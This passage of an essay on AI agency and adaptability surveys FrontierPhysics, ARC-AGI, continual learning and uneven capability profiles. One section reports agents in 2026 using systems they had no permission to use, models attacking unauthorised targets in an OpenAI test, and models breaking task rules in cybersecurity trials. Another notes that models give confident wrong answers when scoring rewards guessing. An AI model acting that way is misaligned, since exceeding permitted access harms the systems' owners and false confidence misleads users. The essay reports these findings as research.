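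### Errors that an agent cannot see

An agent that repairs its errors is much more likely to finish a long job correctly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of making an error on each. It finishes correctly only 0.6% of the time if it never repairs an error, 8% if it notices and repairs half of them, and 61% if it notices and repairs nine in ten.

The calculation assumes that each error has the same chance of being found. But if an agent's check relies on the same wrong assumption as its work, repeating the check will never reveal the error. In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) found this kind of circular check among the typical failures of agents doing research.

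FrontierPhysics consists of 56 projects that 42 physicists had already carried out. Each project took at least two weeks. The agent receives a brief like the one a professor might give at the start of a project, with no method specified, and has ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. To pass, the agent must match the reference values and meet every requirement that the physicist marked as essential. A second AI system judges whether the work meets those requirements.

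Each of the 26 configurations (a model with a particular harness and effort setting) attempted every project three times, for 168 runs each. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 runs, or 27.4%. It got the numbers right in 45.8% of runs, so in nearly one run in five it had correct results but failed an essential requirement. GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%, up from 7.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a few months older.

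Experts then read all 168 runs that GPT-6 Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting and labelled what went wrong in the 143 that failed. A run could have several labels.

| Problem | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that was not rigorous enough | 48% |
| Poor expert intuition, such as missing the main source of error | 34% |
| Failure to find or use the relevant literature | 27% |
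| Missed or misunderstood instructions | 26% |

Mistakes in the physics were less common. When something did not work, agents sometimes persisted without fixing the error, repeatedly adjusting the wrong setting instead of looking for the cause. The labels describe one model, and nine of its runs had failed only because of faults in the grading. They may not apply to Claude Opus 5.5, whose runs the experts did not analyse in the same way.

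FrontierPhysics is a very demanding test of human-level agency. Most adults would pass none of its tasks, and even the physicists had far more than ten hours. A low score therefore does not show that an agent has less agency than ordinary people. But ordinary people also check conclusions by independent means, as when someone who doubts a clock looks at another one.

### Missing information and limits

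An agent can ask good questions when it knows that information is missing, yet fail to notice when it is. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the result, but it gives only examples of this and no success rate. In the simulated kitchens, where the same model had to search for information instead of asking a person, it failed most often because it had not found what it needed. In FrontierPhysics, the agent did not understand some instructions that the physicists thought would be clear to any expert.

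In 2026, several AI agents used systems they did not have permission to use while pursuing assigned goals. They were persistent enough to get round obstacles that would have stopped earlier models, but either did not recognise the limits of the task or did not keep to them. These cases are evidence that persistence can develop well before the judgement people expect to go with it.

Newer models may be better at this. After one such incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack something outside its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx. Breaking some rule is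 much easier than attacking the wrong target, so the two results are compatible, but the second is a reason not to generalise from the first.

### Choosing what is worth doing

AI agents start work when a person or another program gives them a goal. They set many smaller goals along the way, such as fixing one bug to test another part of a program. They are rarely good at deciding which larger goal deserves the effort.

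METR tested this in its November update by asking models to design new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article suggests that one reason is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when nobody can quickly check whether a choice, such as a new research direction, was a good one.

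Poor judgement about goals is different from having no goals. A person with terrible taste in research still wants food, company or a better job without being told to. Developers could give an agent a standing instruction to look for useful projects, and it would start some that nobody had specifically requested. Whether those would count as its own goals is partly a question of definition, but the practical question is whether it would choose its projects well.

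### Wanting first, planning later

Children develop the parts of agency in nearly the opposite order. Babies reach for things they want within their first six months, and by their first birthday many will pull a cloth towards them to get a toy lying on it. They have goals of their own long before they can follow an instruction. Planning takes much longer. Mumford describes five-year-olds as real agents whose plans are still rudimentary, because they cannot yet build a plan out of smaller plans or prepare for different outcomes. He dates adult planning to adolescence and argues that human agency takes about 20 years to develop, through practice, mistakes and feedback from other people.

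An AI agent can plan and carry out a software project that no five-year-old could begin, but unlike a five-year-old, it needs someone to suggest what to do next. Mumford expects that AI, like people, will need long experience of working with others before it can act well among them. His comparison of AI to the slowly maturing frontal lobes of the brain is only an analogy, since engineers can add planning or memory without waiting for a brain to grow. The tungsten cube mistake supports his view better, because more skill at ordering stock would not have prevented it.

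How close AI systems are to human agency depends on the people and tasks used for comparison. Most adults could not do any of METR's longer software tasks, so the best agents are already far beyond the typical adult on those. But typical adults also keep a home and a job going for decades, while their goals change, nobody writes down their instructions, and they have to live with their mistakes. Agents still fail most often on the tests closest to this, which involve messy projects with no automatic checks along the way. These tests also require an agent to learn and remember how a particular household or workplace runs, which takes adaptability as much as agency.

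## How close are AI systems to human adaptability?

A new employee can usually learn an unfamiliar booking system in an afternoon and still know how to use it a month later. AI systems have become very good at learning quickly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned a set of new puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical human player. But a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so nothing Astra learns in one game carries over to the next unless the software around it keeps a record.

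### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as chess. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a program's skill may come from knowledge that programmers put in or from millions of practice games. With enough of either, Chollet argues, developers can give any level of skill to a system that cannot cope with anything new.

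He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knew and how much practice it had. His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training. For a single task, the credit for reaching a set level of skill is roughly

*D* / (*P* + *E*),

where *D* is how far the task goes beyond what the practice covered, *P* is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and *E* is how much it took in from practice. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 200. If they started with the same knowledge, the first gets more credit. But if she grew up playing a very similar game, her *P* is larger and her lead shrinks or disappears.

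One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. It suits adaptability well, but a test based on it can easily miss whether the learning lasts. A player who mastered the card game in 20 hands and forgot it overnight would do as well on a test that same evening as a player who remembered it.

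### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Chollet published the paper with a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one kind of task, the first grid of each pair contains several scattered shapes and the second contains only the largest. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the tasks rely only on core knowledge, such as a grasp of objects and simple geometry, so training on most of the internet should help little.

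For several years that seemed to be true. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most other approaches did no better until 2024. Scores then rose because models were allowed to do more computation on each task. One method, test-time training, adjusted a model's weights on the puzzle's own examples before the model answered, and it reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. That December, OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning, scored 75.7%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

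ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its rules combine several steps or give symbols a meaning. For example, a key in the corner might pair each colour with a number of holes, so the test-taker must count the holes in every shape and recolour it to match. People take about five minutes on average per task, up from 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computing power, solved 24%. OpenAI now reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

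Those scores probably overstate how adaptable the models are, because developers can train a model to be good at ARC puzzles specifically, much as they can with chess. A model can invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the results, millions of times over. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a sign that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and Gemini 3 wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Both match ARC's colour code, although nobody had given the model the code or mentioned ARC.

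A much smaller model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 through practice alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, roughly o3's score on the hidden tasks, but only about 17% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2. The network can process only coloured grids, so it could not learn to use a booking system.

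### Learning a game without the rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game called cd82 in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a small target picture, and that the container must face the right way before each pour. Every game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

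The score depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on how many levels the player completes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, its score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap for very fast play. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking does not count as a move. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. By April the foundation was using roughly the median of the players who finished the level.

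An ordinary person would score far below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of these sessions that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

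The best scores on the hidden games rose very quickly. These are the results with ARC Prize's standard harness:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In the spring, when every model still scored below 1%, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a single key did but failed to work out the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the keys for rotating and pouring by its sixth move, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container first. Stored knowledge could also mislead the models. GPT-5.5 likened one game to Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and bricks, and wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

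Astra was much better at turning what it saw into rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra made up a compact algebraic shorthand as it played, and used it to record where things were and which moves to make next. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness instead of the standard one. In another run with that harness, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

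### Where the adaptability is

Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's, with the same weights but different access to its earlier reasoning. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only the notes in its visible reply. OpenAI's harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses the earlier part of a long session.

Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed old material instead of cutting it. Constantin also warns against the widely repeated comparison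 of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large jump.

A model's general skill at working out rules is in its weights, but everything it has learned about a particular game is in the record of the session. If the harness throws part of that record away, the model has to relearn what that part contained.

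According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks it is fair to give a model better memory for the test through general settings available to all of a provider's customers, but not through a harness made for the benchmark. This seems right, because a purpose-built harness can contain its designers' adaptability rather than the model's. In one ARC Prize trial, a harness made by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports about 99% for a harness in which two Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. But that result is self-reported and comes from public games whose format the designers knew.

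The result in OpenAI's harness gives a better comparison between Astra and people than the standard result, because human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Even the lower score of 62.7% is probably better than an average person would do on the hidden games, if OpenAI's estimate that an average person would score 48% on the easier public games is about right.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this general AI

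ARC Prize defines general AI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra meets this definition. The games are small, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level ends in a definite win. In an office, by contrast, colleagues change their minds and there is no clear signal that a job is good enough.

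The games may also no longer be as unfamiliar as they were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. In one of Ning's games with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. We would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had learned many typical game rules in training, but Ning's results cannot show how Anthropic trained it.

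Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it. But it also handled the hidden bolts in the simulated kitchen far better than Claude Opus 5.5 did, which is some evidence in its favour from outside ARC. This is only one puzzle, but it has little in common with ARC's grids of coloured cells.

Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games in that set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried. Chollet's definition excludes these costs because it measures how much experience a learner needs, but someone deciding whether to hire a person or run a model would have to include them.

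### Learning that lasts

A typical human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took about seven minutes. Players have to remember the early levels during the later ones, but they aren't retested a month later to see what they have retained. The test therefore measures adaptation within a task and provides almost no evidence about continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience without losing earlier abilities.

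Continuing to train a network's weights after release could make its learning last, but it can also damage old skills, because the network stores its skills in shared weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, then trained it only on adding two. It soon lost the ability to add one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A child who learns her two-times table may mix up a few answers, but she doesn't forget how to count.

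Developers of commercial models have another reason to be cautious about letting models learn from use, which is that millions of people share the same weights. A model that learned from one customer could reveal that customer's secrets to another, and a customer could deliberately teach it something false. Developers could give each customer a separate set of updates, but they would then have to check that each resulting model was still safe and competent.

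For now, most systems rely on the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Models have become much better at using it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8% on a test that requires picking out one of eight similar passages from between half a million and a million tokens. But a million tokens is only about 750,000 words. An assistant that took in 20,000 words a day from emails, meetings and documents would fill a window that size in less than six weeks and then have to leave things out.

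An AI system can store much more in notes and searchable records than in its context window, and it can also save programs, which are closer to skills. In a further ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run its own code while playing. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, and later a model of how the patrols moved. If it kept those programs, it could use them in a similar game a year later.

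This works only for skills that someone can write down precisely. A shop assistant who has dealt with thousands of customers can often tell which of them are about to lose patience, but she could not put most of what she knows into a manual. A model given her notes would start like a new colleague with good instructions, but it would not improve with experience.

Researchers have made progress on updating a model's weights with less forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on old questions. With ordinary retraining, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. The researchers then gave the model a large set of memory slots and updated only those that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned the new facts just as well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

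*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a training method that uses a model's existing capacity for in-context learning. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given a worked example in its input. The student attempts the task, and training moves its weights towards the teacher's predictions at each step. Because the student learns from its own attempts and from a version of itself, its weights change less than they would if it copied answers from another source. A single model trained this way learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

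These results suggest that catastrophic forgetting is a problem engineers can reduce, and perhaps solve, rather than a fixed limit of neural networks. But they are still far from what people do. The researchers chose what the model should learn, prepared the material and decided when to train it. An employee has to work out for herself which few lessons from a year of work are worth keeping, and some of what her colleagues tell her will be wrong.

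### How much experience a learner needs

Children learn to talk from far less language than AI companies use to train their models. The BabyLM project, which trains models on roughly as much language as a child hears, allows 100 million words in its main category. That limit is based on an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3, a leading open model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times the BabyLM limit.

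The gap is smaller for grammar than these figures suggest. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best entry did better on the organisers' language tests than a model trained on trillions of words. But a BabyLM model encodes very little knowledge of the world and cannot reason or hold a conversation as a 12-year-old can. Most of the extra text seems to go towards abilities that children acquire largely in other ways.

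Counting words also leaves out most of a child's experience. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in many times more data through the eyes than a large language model does as text. This is a reasonable objection to the figure of 100,000, but it does not fully explain why children need so few words, because children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

In 2025, as The Yale Review reports, Ilya Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". In the same interview he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first, but more extreme.

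One reply is that evolution has given people a great deal of training too. If pretraining corresponds to evolution as well as childhood, comparing it with childhood alone understates how much training people have had. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which are very old, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Chollet also gives a reason for doubt, which is that evolution can write very little information into the genes, and only facts that have been stable for a long time. He thinks people share most of this built-in knowledge with other primates. Evolution could still have given people a better way of learning, which is close to what Sutskever thinks models lack.

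Astra's results are stronger evidence against Sutskever's claim, because they came after his remark and concern new tasks. Astra needed about half as many moves as people to learn an unfamiliar game, but it should have needed many more if models generalised dramatically worse than people at everything. In Chollet's terms, its *E* was small. But its *P* was enormous, since it had been trained on a large part of what people have written about games, logic and programming, and may also have been trained on games of the same kind. The human testers also had a lifetime of experience, though far less than Astra, and nobody has a good way to measure *P* for either. So Sutskever's claim no longer holds for the number of moves in short, closed games, but it still looks right about the total amount of experience a model needs before it can learn that quickly.

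## What makes the profile of abilities uneven, and will it even out?

An AI that learns a new game faster than most people but has to learn it again the next day has what researchers call a jagged profile. The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers than those without it. But on a business case that combined a spreadsheet with interview notes, they were about 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right conclusion. Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", in which AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that look no harder.

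O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces how the word "jagged" spread. On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that he had come up with the term "jagged intelligence" for models that solve complex mathematics problems but get some very easy ones wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Mollick replied that his paper had used a similar phrase, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. By April 2025 Mollick was writing of "Jagged AGI", which he applied to models that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that finding where they fail often takes human expertise (quoted in Willison, 2025).

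Karpathy's term describes the model's uneven abilities, but the consultants struggled because they couldn't tell which tasks to give it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a separate obstacle, because a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use if users don't know where it is reliable. Users can learn where a model fails even if its abilities stay just as uneven.

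### Measuring unevenness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. For each task, they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. They then clip *z* at a limit, for example 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all *N* tasks:

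*J* = √[ Σ(*z* − *z̄*)² / *N* ],

where *z̄* is their average. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a *J* of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them.

Their worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest marked out of 15, and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
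| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, *z* = +1.99 | 14.25, *z* = +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 75%, *z* = +0.47 |
| *J* | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values. That distance shrank from about 3.0 to 1.8, so by this measure Gemini became smoother.

Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it also shows how using just two tasks can mislead. The AIME average comes from strong mathematics students who qualified for the contest, while the ARC average comes from ordinary adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of +3 in mathematics, which would raise *J* to about 2.0 and 1.3.

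The gap must also shrink as models approach the maximum scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain only about half a standard deviation more on AIME, but 2.6 standard deviations on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47. GPT-6 Astra's 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would bring it close to that, although GPT-5.5, released months earlier, could rarely follow a line through a tangle.

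The choice of tasks affects *J* even more. If a second mathematics contest with the same *z* as the first replaced the puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro's *J* would be 0. A test of remembering last week's conversations, with a *z* of −3, would raise it to about 2.6.

Clipping can also hide progress. Adults average 94% on BabyVision. If their standard deviation were five points, every model below 79% would get the same *z* of −3, so a rise from 50% to 79% would leave *J* unchanged. Morris and colleagues favour a profile of ten to twenty broad abilities, which limits the effect of one odd choice, but they leave measuring real models to future work.

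### A profile with ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) already gives such a profile. It defines general AI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

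| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on the storage tests, which resemble everyday requests such as repeating an address given earlier in the day or summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. On the retrieval tests, both scored four out of six for fluency, which covers tasks like listing uses for a pencil, and zero out of four for avoiding invented facts.

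The total score doubled, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. This profile became slightly more uneven between 2023 and 2025, as the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points. Google's two-task example, by contrast, became more even between two 2025 models.

The profile is a weaker test of common sense, agency and adaptability than its breadth suggests. Both models got full marks for common sense, but the sample questions are easy, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. A card-sorting test of adaptation is worth one point, which GPT-5 did not get. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency. Planning a trip earns a point, but no task requires a system to pursue a goal for weeks, so an AI could score 100% and still be unable to run a shop.

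Other critics object to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for memory storage still gets nine points from the two, and doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which multiply the scores together, so one very low score sharply lowers the result. GPT-5's four working-memory scores (100, 0, 25 and 50) have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9. The geometric mean depends heavily on how the zero is handled. A true zero would make it zero, so the published figure implies that about 0.0001 was used instead. Using 1 would give 18.8. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

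In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would surely do better at vision and at working out rules. Their memory score would depend on whether saved notes count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, for example by rereading a huge conversation because it cannot store what it learned. They argue that this fails for work that builds up over weeks.

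### What text contains and what it omits

GPT-4's best scores were in general knowledge and in reading and writing, the abilities a model can learn most directly from text. This is only a correlation, but an experiment supports a causal link. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many documents in the training data mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models were much more accurate when there were thousands of such documents than when there were a few. When the researchers removed many of these documents and trained a new model on the rest, it did worse on the questions whose documents were missing.

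This establishes a cause for failures with facts, but not for failures with skills such as following a line. Chen and colleagues blame the latter on turning pictures into words, and tested a way around this by having image generators draw the answer instead of stating it. The best of the three generators got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes or correctly traced a line between two points. If the only difficulty were putting the answer into words, drawing should have helped more. However, image generators may be poor at reasoning or following instructions, so the result does not rule out a loss of detail at an earlier stage.

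Missing text cannot explain every gap either. Written law is plentiful, yet every agent scored zero on the long legal tasks in GDPx.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning can strengthen skills that pretraining leaves weak. Morris and colleagues recall that GPT-3 handled complex language tasks in 2020 but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. GPT-5 got full marks in every branch of mathematics that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became widespread between the two models, but models also grew larger and training data improved, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

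The BabyVision training experiment comes closer, because it changed only one thing. Chen and colleagues took Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model with about eight billion weights, and gave it reinforcement learning on 1,400 visual puzzles. The model made ten attempts at each puzzle, and attempts with the right final answer earned a reward. Training lasted about three days. These are some of the results on the BabyVision test itself:

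| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a flat pattern | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| Logical patterns | 11.9% | 26.2% |
| Spatial understanding | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Following lines and paths | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| All questions | 13.1% | 17.9% |

Training with rewards therefore improved some skills and not others, even though the training puzzles covered all four of the test's main categories. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which does little to help it visually follow a curve. Performance on lines and paths clearly did not improve, but it probably did not get worse either, since a drop of 1.2 points is about as large as the usual difference between runs.

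The experiment was small, and the training puzzles were easier than the test. Before training, the model solved 34.2% of the training puzzles and 13.1% of BabyVision. A larger model trained on more and harder puzzles might improve at following lines too. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that a developer can close any gap just by rewarding correct answers.

Rewards are also harder to use where no program can check the answer, as with the choice of research goals. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable tasks may make models' abilities more uneven, and that broader pretraining data may make them more even. Developers could test this by measuring a model's abilities before and after each stage of training, but Morris and colleagues present no such measurements.

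### What developers choose to improve

Two models with similar designs and largely the same internet training text can still have very different profiles. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 less than a week later. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini scored 49.7% on BabyVision and Claude 14.2%, although Claude was among the best models at programming. On one small set of questions about tracing lines, Gemini answered 83.3% correctly and Claude got none right. Google may have trained harder on images or found a better way to feed them to the model. Either way, such a large difference between rivals suggests that part of the gap in vision reflects companies' priorities rather than a limit of the technology.

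Public tests influence those priorities. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares tuning models for leaderboards to cramming for an exam. The comparison is fair when practice on one type of question improves nothing else, but steady progress on a test can also mean that the ability has improved.

A test's mix of questions also affects which weaknesses look worth fixing. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that a benchmark understates an organisation's losses if the organisation mostly uses the system for the tasks it handles worst. Suppose a model gets 90% right on routine questions and 60% on unusual ones. If nine-tenths of a benchmark's questions are routine, the model's error rate is 13%, and halving its routine errors improves the score by 4.5 points, while halving its unusual errors improves it by 2. In an office where 70% of questions are unusual, the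 error rate would be 31%, and halving the unusual errors would cut it by 14 points. A developer that looks only at the benchmark will work on routine errors, although reducing unusual ones would help that office more.

Scoring rules can preserve a weakness. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 led tests of knowledge, agentic work and abstract visual puzzles, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that it was more likely to give wrong answers confidently. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that ordinary marking encourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was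 above 50%. This gap might close fairly quickly if developers and test designers changed what they reward.

### Missing machinery

Memory storage is the best candidate for a gap that the other causes do not explain. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4, with better training and twice the total score, yet both models scored zero on memory storage because neither could change its weights during use. More text about memory would not have helped. Adding machinery does help, at least for short periods. For example, a harness that kept more of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning improved its play at unfamiliar games. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that continually adjusts the weights to take in new experience, which is close to what recent research on continual learning attempts.

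A body may be another missing part, because people learn by acting on the world, as The Yale Review points out. Evidence that acting matters for animals comes from a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but afterwards only the kittens that had walked could use their sight to place their paws and avoid a steep drop. The kittens that had been carried caught up after a short time moving about freely.

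That experiment concerns movement guided by sight, so it is weak evidence that reasoning or everyday judgement needs a body. Lack of a body also doesn't explain why one model scores three times as high as another on BabyVision, since neither has one. Lack of bodily experience is a more plausible cause of clumsiness in robots than of errors in everyday judgement, such as the advice to leave the car at home.

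### One gap at a time, or all together?

These causes suggest different futures. If gaps persist because developers have not yet worked on them, they should close in whatever order developers choose. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect something like this, and say the remaining work on general AI will mostly be "business-as-usual research and engineering". Khoja, who worked on *A Definition of AGI*, gives a 50% chance that an AI will score at least 95% on that paper's scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the article saying that newer models have made him more confident. His forecast requires real progress on memory, because an AI cannot total 95% if it earns less than half the marks for any of the ten abilities.

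The record on published tests supports him. Clock reading, ARC's grid puzzles and later its games all looked like stubborn weaknesses, but scores on each rose quickly once developers had a test to aim at. However, success on a test can come from practising for it, and tests are easier to write for short tasks with clear answers than for learning on the job over several weeks.

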